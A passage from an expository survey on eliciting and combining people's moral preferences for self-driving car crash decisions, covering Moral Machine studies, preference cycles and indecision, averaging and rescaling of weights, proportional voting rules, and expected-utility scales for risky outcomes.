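In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to talk through three choices between kidney patients and explain their reasons. Two of the choices were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in the earlier study had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

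Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that doesn't fit a fixed weight per unit. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average. A builder can handle rules like these by recoding the feature, for example by replacing the number of dependents with a yes or no.

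Other interviewees, seven of the 20, seemed to ignore a feature when the two patients differed only slightly on it. This causes a deeper problem. For example, someone might disregard differences of less than five years of life gained and then choose the patient with more dependents.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | none |
| B | 16 | one |
| C | 12 | two |

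Suppose a respondent prefers B to A and C to B because the difference in years within each pair is too small for her to consider. But she prefers A to C because those two differ by eight years, which is too much for her to ignore. Her answers form a cycle, and she would give the same three answers tomorrow. Recoding her answers can't remove the cycle, and repeating the questions would only make it look more certain.

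In this case it makes sense to show her the cycle. Keswani and colleagues describe ignoring small differences as a way to simplify a hard decision, so she might be happy to drop the shortcut once she sees that it caused the cycle. She might also stand by all three answers, and then a builder who needs a ranking has to overrule one of them knowing she meant it.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. An ordinary questionnaire would have recorded their choices as if they were sure.

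### Indecision behind a forced choice

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) went back to the same 20 interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 people, eight of whom showed them in at least two of their three choices. The number is higher than six partly because they also counted hedging, self-correction and going back and forth. One interviewee said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

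One explanation is that a person has several priorities instead of a single overall score. For example, someone may want to save as many people as possible and also want to save members of her own family. If a trolley threatens a thousand strangers on one track and her mother on the other, she may be unable to decide because these priorities strongly favor opposite choices. If it will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, she may be unable to decide because neither priority has much bearing on the choice.

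Flanigan and Si distinguish the two cases by adding up the evidence for each option separately. Call the totals s⁺ and s⁻, with each priority's contribution multiplied by its importance to the person. They then calculate

r = s⁺ + s⁻ and κ = s⁺ − s⁻

where r measures how much is at stake and κ is the lead of one option over the other. If r is below some threshold, the person is indifferent. If r is high enough but the lead is too small a share of it, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a clear preference. The table applies this to some invented numbers, assuming that r must be at least 0.25 and that the lead must be at least a quarter of r.

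| Choice | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand strangers or her mother | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | conflict |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | indifference |
| Five strangers or one | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | clear preference |

A logit model uses only κ, so it predicts the same near-even split for the first two choices. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual random-utility models are a special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and each dilemma can be judged independently of the others. In that case, nobody is undecided, and forcing a choice does no harm.

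The researchers used simulations to estimate the harm when people are sometimes undecided. Each simulated person had hidden weights for five features and chose which of the candidates should receive a benefit. When undecided, the person either tossed a coin, went by the most important feature that favoured one side, or picked the candidate most similar to themselves. The researchers then fitted an ordinary logit model to the forced answers.

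| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices. Forcing an answer made little difference on average, because the direction of the fitted weights was still roughly correct. For a car, the worst cases matter more than the average, because it may face a crash unlike anything in the questionnaire.

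### Letting people say they can't decide

A builder could instead add an "I can't decide" button. An undecided answer can be just as informative as a choice. In the earlier question, the car leaves its lane either way and kills two adults or one child. A forced answer shows only whether the child's weight c is above or below 2, which leaves half the triangle of possible weights.

Now suppose she reports indecision whenever the two scores are within 0.2 of each other. If she can't decide, c must be between 1.8 and 2.2, which leaves 36 per cent of the triangle. A clear choice in either direction leaves 32 per cent, because the builder also learns that the scores weren't close. Each of these three answers therefore rules out more of the triangle than either forced choice would.

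Flanigan and Si found a similar advantage in their simulations. With both thresholds at 0.4, a method that used reports of indecision had almost recovered the true weights after about 25 questions, with an error below 0.05 out of a possible 2. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers and 0.34 for a method that discarded every undecided answer. Letting people report indifference and conflict separately made almost no difference, so a single button for indecision may be enough.

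These results are promising, but real people may benefit less. Flanigan and Si point out that people might press the button just to avoid thinking. Their simulated people also never make mistakes in reporting indifference, because the model adds random error only to the other responses. At the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided most of the time, forced answers did better. (That comparison assumes that undecided people can still answer in a perfectly well-behaved way, which is unlikely.)

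There is evidence that people will use such an option. Flanigan and Si cite kidney experiments by McElfresh and colleagues in which participants often did. People seldom chose the third option in the experiment by Gros and colleagues, but that option was for the car to take no action. Since inaction has consequences of its own, someone who couldn't decide had no particular reason to choose it.

### Priorities about the whole rule

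Some people care about the overall pattern of a car's decisions, which a question about one crash can't capture. One such priority, from Flanigan and Si's trolley example, is that the rule shouldn't put a disproportionate share of the harm on any protected group.

Suppose a car will face two crashes, and in each it can save either a man or a woman. A respondent wants one man and one woman to survive. In the first crash, she wants the car to save the woman if it will save the man in the second, and the man otherwise. If a questionnaire asks her about the first crash without mentioning the second, her preference supports both answers equally.

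Flanigan and Si prove the general result, using an equivalent example about sharing two goods between two people. Their proof assumes that people give equal consideration to every possible way of handling the other cases. The evidence for the two options then cancels out exactly, so the answers contain no information about the priority. Neither more questions of the same kind nor a cleverer analysis will reveal it.

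The resulting function can be very bad by the respondent's own standards. Suppose nine-tenths of what she cares about is equality between the sexes and one-tenth is saving women. Her answers reflect only the smaller concern, so the fitted function always ranks saving the woman first. On a scale where fully satisfying both priorities scores 1, saving one man and one woman scores 0.95, while always saving the woman scores 0.1.

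Flanigan and Si also describe a case in which the priority does affect the answers but the builder misreads it. If a respondent wants women to be 52 per cent of the survivors, she leans slightly towards saving the woman in every question. A model that treats each crash separately will therefore save the woman every time. This model fits her answers perfectly, but its choices are far from the near-even split she wanted.

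A priority of this kind can also make answers seem contradictory, and Flanigan and Si note that it can even produce cycles. A real respondent might also balance her answers against earlier ones, which their theory doesn't account for. For example, she might save the man this time because she saved the woman last time. A builder would see this as noise or a change of mind, although she is following the same principle throughout.

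Some researchers propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning the descriptions into formulas, and using comparisons only to estimate how much each priority matters. They haven't tested this on anyone. The method would still need other kinds of questions to find priorities that don't affect how people answer comparisons, and two people who both ask for "fairness" may need different formulas.

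### Offering equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave users no way to ask for equal treatment. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people's answers about self-driving cars change when equal treatment is one of the options. Awad and colleagues published a reply.

Equal treatment differs from the other two options because it rules out age as a reason without settling who dies. A car that ignores age could toss a coin between a child and an old man, or it could always stay in its lane. Someone who asks for equal treatment hasn't said which of these the car should do.

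The two formats can therefore produce different functions from the same person. If the respondent asks for age to be ignored, a child's death must count the same as an adult's, so c is 1. But in answer 3 she had the car swerve into an adult to save a child, which requires c to be greater than 1. She may have meant both answers. She preferred to save the child when choosing between two outcomes, but preferred to ignore age when choosing a policy. Asking question 3 again won't resolve this, because she would probably give the same answer. The builder has to ask which answer she wants the car to follow.

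### When adaptive questions go wrong

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that adaptive questioning, such as choosing each question to halve the region of possible weights, depends on three assumptions. The person's preferences must stay the same during the questionnaire, the builder must have chosen a suitable type of model, and the answers can't be too noisy.

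The researchers used simulated respondents to test what happens when each assumption fails. They compared two adaptive methods of choosing questions with asking random ones. One method asked about the pair closest to the current boundary between the two choices. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the question expected to give the most information.

| What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferences changed partway, with few features | The Bayesian method recovered and beat random questions |
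| Preferences changed drastically, with many features | Both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions, or worse |
| The person's decision rule was very different from the model | Adaptive and random questions did about equally well |
| The person made more mistakes on close calls | The Bayesian method still beat random questions |
| The person's weights varied at random | Adaptive questions were better only if the variation was small |

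A change in someone's preferences is damaging because the method has used earlier answers to choose questions that suit their old preferences. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the old preferences influence the results less.

The kidney studies give some idea of which problems to expect. People often make mistakes on close calls. The Bayesian method can handle these mistakes, but it will need more questions than if answers were perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about where a person's preferences switch from one option to the other, but are also the questions people answer least reliably. The thresholds and shortcuts in the interviews are more worrying, because a method that assumes additive weights will choose its questions without accounting for them.

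An adaptive method can hide conflicts like the one revealed by the respondent's fifth answer. After her first four answers, every point in the triangle implied that the car should stay and kill one child rather than swerve and kill three adults. An adaptive method would therefore have skipped question 5, leaving the builder with a precise set of weights and no sign that additive weights were wrong for her. A questionnaire should include some questions chosen at random and some whose answers the model already predicts.

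## Combining the answers of many people

Even after a builder resolves every contradiction within each person's answers, the group's combined answers can still be contradictory. Suppose a car can stay in its lane and kill three adults, swerve left and kill one child, or swerve right and kill two adults. Ann, Ben and Carla each have consistent preferences that fit additive weights, with an adult's death counting as 1. The last three columns give each person's loss scores, where lower is better.

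| Person | Child's weight | Lane weight | Stay | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Ben | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Carla | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Ann and Carla would rather stay than swerve left. Ann and Ben would rather swerve left than right. Ben and Carla would rather swerve right than stay. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. It has the same form as a cycle in one respondent's answers, but here nobody has made a mistake, so asking again won't help.

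Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more outcomes, any rule that always turns individual rankings into a group ranking must let one person dictate the result, sometimes override a unanimous preference, or let the order of two outcomes depend on how people rank a third. The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, but a builder with fitted weights also has scores, which can be added up across people.

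### A summary of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu and colleagues combined people's answers to the Moral Machine in four steps. First, people compared pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 users, or about 14 per user.

Next, they fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers by maximum likelihood. They described each outcome by 23 features: a count for each of the 20 characters, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The features don't include whether the car swerves, so if one adult pedestrian dies either way and the signals are the same, the finished function returns a tie, even if people strongly dislike swerving.

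The third step averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one, in advance, because there is no time to run a million models during a crash. Ideally, the single list would reproduce the average of everyone's predicted rankings, but Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute that. They matched utilities instead, and proved that the averaged weights give every outcome a utility as close as possible to the average of the individual utilities.

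At run time, the summary model predicts how a population would rank the options the car has, and a voting rule picks the winner. This last step is meant only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

### Why the voting rule doesn't matter

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost any voting rule will do under their model, even though voting rules often pick different winners. The rule has to be anonymous (all voters count the same), neutral (it treats all outcomes the same) and monotonic (moving an outcome up in someone's ranking never hurts it). Every such rule picks the outcome with the best summary score as the winner or a joint winner.

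A small example shows why the theorem also holds for the logit model. Outcomes A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Each voter ranks an outcome first with a probability proportional to its strength, then chooses between the remaining two in the same way. On average, sixty voters would produce these rankings.

| A above B | Voters | The same ranking with A and B swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
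| A, B, C | 20 | B, A, C | 15 |
| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | C, B, A | 4 |

In every row, the ranking with A above B has more voters. Suppose some rule accepts B and rejects A. Now suppose the surplus voters in each row (five, five and two) swap A and B in their rankings. This only raises B and lowers A, so by monotonicity the rule still accepts B and rejects A. But the swap also exchanges the two columns of numbers, which gives the original election with the names A and B exchanged. By neutrality, the rule must now accept A and reject B, which is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

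A related theorem covers what happens when some of the car's options disappear. In general, removing losing options can change the winner. The Borda count, for example, gives an outcome one point per voter for each outcome that voter ranks below it. If half the voters rank five outcomes X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V, then X wins. If U and V are removed, Y wins. A car shouldn't switch from X to Y because two worse options are blocked. Under the summary model, it won't if it uses the Borda count or the Copeland rule, which counts how many other outcomes each outcome beats by majority. Noothigattu and colleagues call this property stability.

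Both theorems assume that one score per outcome describes the whole population, and that voters differ only by independent errors of the same size around that score. In such a population, most voters prefer whichever of two outcomes has the better score, so there are no cycles. Real populations may not fit this assumption. Averaging the weights of Ann, Ben and Carla gives 2.8 for a child and 0.9 for the lane, so staying scores 3, swerving left 3.7 and swerving right 2.9. A population simulated from these averages would mostly prefer swerving right to swerving left, although two of the three people prefer the opposite. The theorems are correct, but they apply only after averaging has removed the disagreements that make voting rules give different results.

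Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models could represent people more accurately, but concede that their theory of voting would not apply to it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) shows that many rules still agree under the weaker condition that the majority preferences in the model are transitive. The majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Carla are not transitive, so their example fails this condition too.

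### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report high accuracy, but each figure compares one computed winner with another.

| Test | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters, weights learned from 30 answers each | the same procedure with their true weights | 84.3% |
| Simulated voters, weights learned from 100 answers each | the same procedure with their true weights | 92.4% |
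| Moral Machine, averaged weights, 2 options | Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models | 98.2% |
| Moral Machine, averaged weights, 10 options | Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models | 95.1% |

The 98.2 per cent shows that averaging the models gives nearly the same results as letting them vote. It doesn't measure how closely the models resemble the people, so it isn't comparable with the 75.6 per cent that Agrawal and colleagues found when they tested additive weights against people's actual answers.

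The individual models may be inaccurate. The simulations in the table used 10 features. With 20 features, agreement after 30 answers fell to 74.6 per cent. Moral Machine users gave only about 14 answers for 23 features. With so few answers, some set of weights will usually fit all of them perfectly, as with the single respondent who never wavered. The size of the fitted weights then depends on the software's settings, and people with larger weights have more influence on the average.

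Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few, and point to the shared prior of Kim and colleagues as a remedy. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) instead studies what a few comparisons per person can reveal about the distribution of weights in the population, such as its average and spread, without first estimating each individual's weights. This seems to suit data like the Moral Machine's better, since the car uses only the average.

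### Averaging people who use different scales

The size of people's weights would matter even if every model were perfect. If the list of features doesn't include the lane, Ann, Ben and Carla differ only in how they compare children with adults. For Ann and Ben, a child's death is as bad as 1.2 adult deaths, and for Carla it is as bad as 6. If an adult's death counts as 1 for everyone, the average weight for a child is (1.2 + 1.2 + 6)/3 = 2.8. A car that must kill one child or two adults will therefore spare the child, although Ann and Ben would both spare the adults.

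Rescaling each person's weights to sum to one doesn't change their preferences. Ann and Ben now have weights of about 0.455 for an adult and 0.545 for a child, and Carla has 0.143 and 0.857. The averages are 0.351 and 0.649, so a child counts 1.85 times as much as an adult, and the car now spares the two adults.

| Scale used before averaging | A child's death in adult deaths | Who is spared |
|---|---|---|
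| Adult's weight is 1 | 2.80 | the child |
| Weights sum to 1 | 1.85 | the two adults |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 1.75 | the two adults |
| Child's weight is 1 | 1.64 | the two adults |

Each scale requires an assumption about how different people's concerns compare. Fixing the adult's weight assumes that an adult's death matters equally to all three people, so Carla must care five times as much about a child's death as Ann does. Making the weights sum to one assumes that everyone has the same total concern to divide between adults and children. The answers determine only the ratios between each person's weights, so we can't use them to tell which assumption is right.

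Fixing the size of the errors in a random-utility model doesn't solve the problem, because the scale of a person's weights then depends on how consistently they answer. Suppose Ann answers so consistently that her fitted weights are 5 and 6, while Ben's are 1 and 1.2 and Carla's are 1 and 6. The ratio of the average weights is 1.89, and the car spares the adults. Ann has more influence than Carla because she answers more consistently, which doesn't seem a good reason to give her more say over who dies.

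Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, describe rescaling as a way to give all voters equal influence. They point out that without it, one person with an extreme enough weight can outweigh everybody else. Equal influence is a reasonable rule for a vote, but it is a decision about fairness, not evidence that people care equally.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi to justify weighted sums of people's utilities. Roughly, if the group's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be such a sum. This theorem, too, leaves open how much each person should count, and choosing a scale for each person's utility amounts to deciding that.

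*Combining individual preference utility functions*, a post from Stuart Armstrong's project, suggests weighting people by the intensity of their preferences. It raises the concern that simple addition gives majorities too much power, and considers ignoring any preference about other people. Ignoring those preferences would leave almost nothing to combine in crash dilemmas, since respondents are judging the deaths of strangers. A commenter proposes dividing each person's utilities by how much they would expect to lose if a randomly chosen person decided. In a single dilemma with two options, this gives the same result as a majority vote, because people in a small minority already expect to lose most of what is at stake, so the division reduces their weight.

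A builder could also discard the scores and let people vote on rankings. Ge and colleagues study how much total utility this can lose. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best possible total and the total the rule achieves. For *d* features, they give a rule whose distortion is at most *d*³ regardless of the number of voters and outcomes, and note that no rule without randomness can have distortion of lower order than *d*². These results don't carry over directly to crashes because Ge and colleagues rescale each outcome's features, and each voter's weights, to sum to one. This rescaling would make killing five adults the same as killing one.

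### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer and colleagues examined averaging in a simplified population of two groups, with identical weights within each group. They represent each list of weights as an arrow of length one, and the arrow for the whole population points in the direction of the average. They assume that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, so the share of dilemmas in which two lists of weights rank the outcomes differently is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees.

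Under this model, a minority of 30 per cent always wins fewer than 30 per cent of the disputes, and it wins even fewer as the groups' preferences move further apart.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they agree | Disputes won by a 30 per cent minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

When the groups are exactly opposed, the average arrow is shorter than the majority's but points the same way, so the majority gets its way in every crash. Averaging is therefore worst for minorities when they disagree most with everyone else.

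Both groups can also misreport their weights. The minority can exaggerate to pull the average its way, but the majority can always choose a report that brings the average back to its own true direction. With a 30 per cent minority, there is a stable outcome if the angle between the groups is below about 155 degrees. The minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, the majority leans about 25 degrees the other way, and neither gains by changing its report. The majority then wins every dispute. At wider angles there is no stable outcome, because one group can always gain by changing its report.

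Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this does not require people to coordinate, provided individuals know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Moral Machine users knew neither, and they had little reason to answer strategically because the website did not control any cars. Campaigners would have a reason if a questionnaire did decide how cars behave, although they would have to work out which answers produce the weights they want.

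One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. This removes the incentive to lie in this two-group case, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another is to pick a person at random and use their weights, which is proportional and gives no one a reason to lie. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. If a single draw set the weights for a whole fleet, a small minority could control how its cars act in every crash for years. A new draw for each crash would give each group its share of the decisions over time.

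### Taking turns

Rules that keep track of past decisions can achieve proportionality over time without a lottery. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. If 51 per cent of voters agree on everything, majority voting gives them every decision. Under the proportional rules, a group that always agrees should get a share of the decisions roughly proportional to its size.

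One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, treats each decision as a load of one unit, shared among the voters who approve of it. Those with less load from earlier decisions take a larger share, which keeps the highest total load on any of them as low as possible. The rule then chooses the option for which that highest total is lowest. Suppose six voters always want one thing and four always want another. The first decision goes to the six, who each take on a load of one-sixth. A second decision in their favour would raise each of their loads to one-third, whereas the four would each have a load of only one-quarter, so it goes to the four. After five decisions, the six have won three and the four have won two.

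Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on Moral Machine data with 197 countries as the voters. They fitted a model to each country's answers, and in each of 100 rounds the country's vote went to whichever of 100 options its model rated highest. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 answers from every country. This model's top-rated option was also the one with the most votes in 84 per cent of rounds, so sampling countries equally did not make it a fair compromise. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly between countries, and the least satisfied quarter of countries did better under them.

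The researchers generated options on which countries disagreed, because countries had very similar preferences among random options. The test therefore shows how the rules resolve disagreements, but it does not measure how common those disagreements are. Each country had one vote, whatever its population.

A rule that takes turns isn't a preference function, because it can choose differently between the same two outcomes on different days. A pedestrian might die because an earlier crash was decided the other way. Letting past decisions affect later ones may be acceptable in hiring, one of the uses Chandak and colleagues have in mind, but it would be hard to explain to the pedestrian's family.

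### Proportional weights that stay fixed

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a proportional method that uses one fixed list of weights. The method takes the angular mean, the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's arrows. If two groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is 30 per cent of the population, the angular mean lies 27 degrees from the majority, and the minority wins exactly 30 per cent of disputes. The paper proves that, for any number of groups, the resulting function will in the long run agree with each group on a share of comparisons at least equal to the group's share of the population. The ordinary average offers no such guarantee and can disagree with a group on every comparison.

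The proof relies on the same assumption about random directions that Feffer and colleagues made, although the angular mean also did well in tests without that assumption. The angular mean still depends on units. For Ann, Ben and Carla, it makes a child's death worth 1.75 adult deaths, but if the builder counts adults in tens, the figure becomes 2.66 and the car spares the child again.

On the original Moral Machine data, the choice of method made almost no difference. Baharav and colleagues used the weight vectors of 137 voters, which were only 21 degrees apart on average. The ordinary and angular means differed by 0.03 degrees, and even the voter who agreed least with the resulting comparisons agreed with about 81 per cent of them.

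To create more conflict, the researchers kept only the two features that made voters differ most. The worst-off voter then agreed with about 0.3 per cent of comparisons under the ordinary average and 1.4 per cent under the angular mean. The angular mean's result counts as proportional because one voter in 137 is entitled to only 0.7 per cent. A rule called Proportional Sequential Borda, which reduces voters' influence as they get their way, raised the worst-off voter's agreement to about 22 per cent. It can do this because it adjusts to each set of options instead of using one fixed list of weights.

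*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a limit on ranking outcomes with a list of weights. The weights order outcomes along a single direction, so they can produce only some of the rankings a group might vote for. For example, if the outcomes are one, two and three adult deaths in lane, there are six possible rankings without ties, and additive weights can produce only two of them, fewest deaths first or most deaths first. A group is unlikely to want the other four. The limit matters more if a group wants the car to stay in lane when an adult is ahead but swerve when a child is, which again requires a combined feature.

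## When the outcomes are uncertain

Every question the respondent answered states exactly who will die, but a car has only probabilities. It might have a 40 per cent chance of hitting the people ahead, and they might survive if it does. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* points out that experimenters have mostly ignored the risk of injury, and *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* lists definitive outcomes as a limitation of its own dilemmas. This matters because a ranking of definite outcomes leaves many choices between risks undecided.

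### One ranking, two choices

A car might have to choose between killing one person for certain and taking a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of killing three people and a 60 per cent chance of killing nobody. The usual score for a risky option is its expected loss, found by multiplying the loss of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

| | Loss for 0, 1 and 3 deaths | One certain death | 40% chance of three deaths | The car's choice |
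|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.2 | kill the one |
| Second scale | 0, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | take the chance |

Both scales put the three outcomes in the same order, so they lead to the same choice whenever the outcomes are certain. Scores are ordinal if only their order matters, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them matter too. Choices between risks need cardinal scores. If one death scores 1 and three deaths score *t*, the car should take the chance when the probability of three deaths is below 1/*t*. That limit is one-third on the first scale and two-thirds on the second, and between those limits the scales lead to opposite choices.

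The ranking alone is enough to settle some risky choices. A 20 per cent chance of killing someone is better than a 50 per cent chance of killing someone, however bad a death is. More generally, one option is better than another on every scale that fits the ranking if, for each outcome, it is no more likely to lead to something at least that bad, and for some outcome it is less likely to. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It doesn't settle the choice about the 40 per cent gamble, which is less likely than the alternative to kill anyone but more likely to kill three people.

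Even with additive weights, a respondent's answers can't determine how much worse one outcome is than another. With a fixed weight per death, three adult deaths score three times as much as one, but squaring every outcome's total score would leave the ranking and all her answers unchanged. If one death scores 1, a 20 per cent chance of three deaths has an expected loss of 0.6 with the original scores, so it is better than one certain death. With the squared scores, its expected loss is 1.8, so it is worse.

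Engineers may choose the curve themselves. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a steering controller with a nonlinear cost function, designed to keep the car away from severe collisions. The aim is sensible, but the shape of such a curve determines how many minor injuries are acceptable to avoid a small chance of a death.

### The conditions for a cardinal scale

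In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between risks fit an expected-loss rule. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) lists the four conditions, which apply to lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, which any ranking needs, and the other two are in the table.

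| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to one between B and C with the same probabilities |

If all four hold, there is a loss score for each outcome such that she always prefers the lottery with the lower expected loss. The scores are unique once the builder has picked a zero and a unit.

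Because of continuity, the builder can offer the respondent one certain death against a chance of three deaths, and vary the chance until she finds the options equally bad. If that happens at 40 per cent, three deaths score 2.5 times as much as one. She may find it hard to name a probability, so the builder can start at 50 per cent, move to 25 or 75 depending on her answer, and keep halving the remaining range.

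Neither continuity nor independence obviously holds in a crash. Suppose A is no damage, B is a broken wing mirror and C is a pedestrian's death. Continuity requires that some probability of killing the pedestrian be small enough to accept in order to save the mirror. Many people would refuse to say that such a probability exists, although they take comparable risks whenever they drive somewhere for fun.

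The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that independence can conflict with fairness. If a car must kill one of two strangers and the respondent considers either death equally bad, independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as picking either stranger. But she may well prefer the coin toss because it gives both strangers a chance of surviving. The builder can accommodate this preference only by treating how the car chose as part of the outcome.

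People also break the expected-utility rule in systematic ways, which is why *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) models drivers with a different theory. The wording of a question alone can change a choice. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When the question described lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When it described deaths, only 22 per cent chose the same option. A builder who asks how many people die could therefore get a different scale from one who asks how many survive.

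### Choice frequencies are not attitudes to risk

A random-utility model already returns scores with meaningful gaps, which the car could use. Suppose 99 per cent of a crowd prefer no deaths to one, and 91 per cent prefer one death to three. The logit formula turns these percentages into gaps of ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6 and ln(91/9) ≈ 2.3. Measured from no deaths, three deaths then score about 1.5 times as much as one. This matches the second scale, so the car would take the 40 per cent chance of killing three people.

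None of these respondents answered a question about a gamble. The gaps partly reflect respondents' errors, which may have been more common on the second question because both options were bad. The gaps also depend on the assumed distribution of errors, since the Thurstone-Mosteller formula gives a ratio of about 1.6 for the same percentages. Expected losses calculated from such weights are reliable only if they match people's choices between actual gambles.

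Chen and Liu start from choices between lotteries instead. They cite evidence that people faced with the same risky choice again choose the same way only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so their model adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility. The probability of choosing a lottery then follows the logit formula, with expected scores in place of the scores of certain outcomes and a parameter σ for the size of the errors.

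Two percentages are enough to work an example by hand. Suppose a respondent repeatedly chooses between one certain death and a chance of three. She takes the chance 80 per cent of the time when the probability of three deaths is 20 per cent, and 20 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent. If *a* and *b* are the losses for one and three deaths, each divided by σ, then

a − 0.2b = ln 4 and a − 0.6b = −ln 4

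so *a* is 2 ln 4 and *b* is 5 ln 4. Three deaths are 2.5 times as bad as one, and her switching point is 40 per cent. Chen and Liu note that choices like these reveal only utility divided by σ, so they fix the range of the utilities at 0 to 1. The switching point doesn't depend on σ, because more careless answers shrink *a* and *b* in the same proportion.

With many lotteries, their method doesn't assume a formula for the utility curve. The likelihood depends only on the curve's values at the outcomes in the questions, so they estimate those values and join the points with straight lines. They find the best values by convex optimisation, which doesn't get stuck at a fit that is only locally best. They also require the curve to rise with better outcomes, to have a limited slope and to be concave, meaning that the person is averse to risk. In tests with a simulated investor, adding these constraints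 gave better estimates than using the choices alone.

Assuming concavity is reasonable for investors but questionable for crashes. If utility is concave in the number of survivors, each further death must be at least as bad as the one before, so three deaths must be at least three times as bad as one. The method would raise the respondent's ratio from 2.5 to 3 and move her switching point to one-third. At a 35 per cent chance of three deaths, the car would then kill the one person, although her answers favour taking the chance. A builder could drop the assumption, but would then need more answers.

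### Several kinds of harm

Chen and Liu's curve has only one variable, but crashes involve several. In *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (*Decision Analysis*, 2022), Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua propose a general tree of objectives for an automated car, ways to measure them and utility functions that combine them. Two of the three also summarise the approach in *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Jamson, Risvas and colleagues. The objectives include fewer deaths and injuries inside and outside the car, shorter trips, lower fuel consumption, less damage to infrastructure and less harm to the manufacturer's reputation. Designers, owners and policymakers can set the weights to suit their own ethical views. The summary presents this as an alternative to using Moral Machine answers.

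The utility function is multiplicative. In the textbook version, with harm to passengers *x* and harm to pedestrians *y* each running from 0 to 1, the loss is

k₁x + k₂y + K k₁k₂xy

where *K* makes the total 1 when both harms are at their worst. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1, *K* is zero and the function is additive.

The extra term matters when harms can occur together. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 50 per cent chance of killing both a passenger and a pedestrian, and otherwise harms nobody. Another is certain to kill exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to die. Both manoeuvres kill one person on average.

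| Weight on each person | Both or neither | Exactly one | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | exactly one |
| 0.5 (additive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | both or neither |

All three functions rank the certain outcomes identically, so only a question about risk can separate them.

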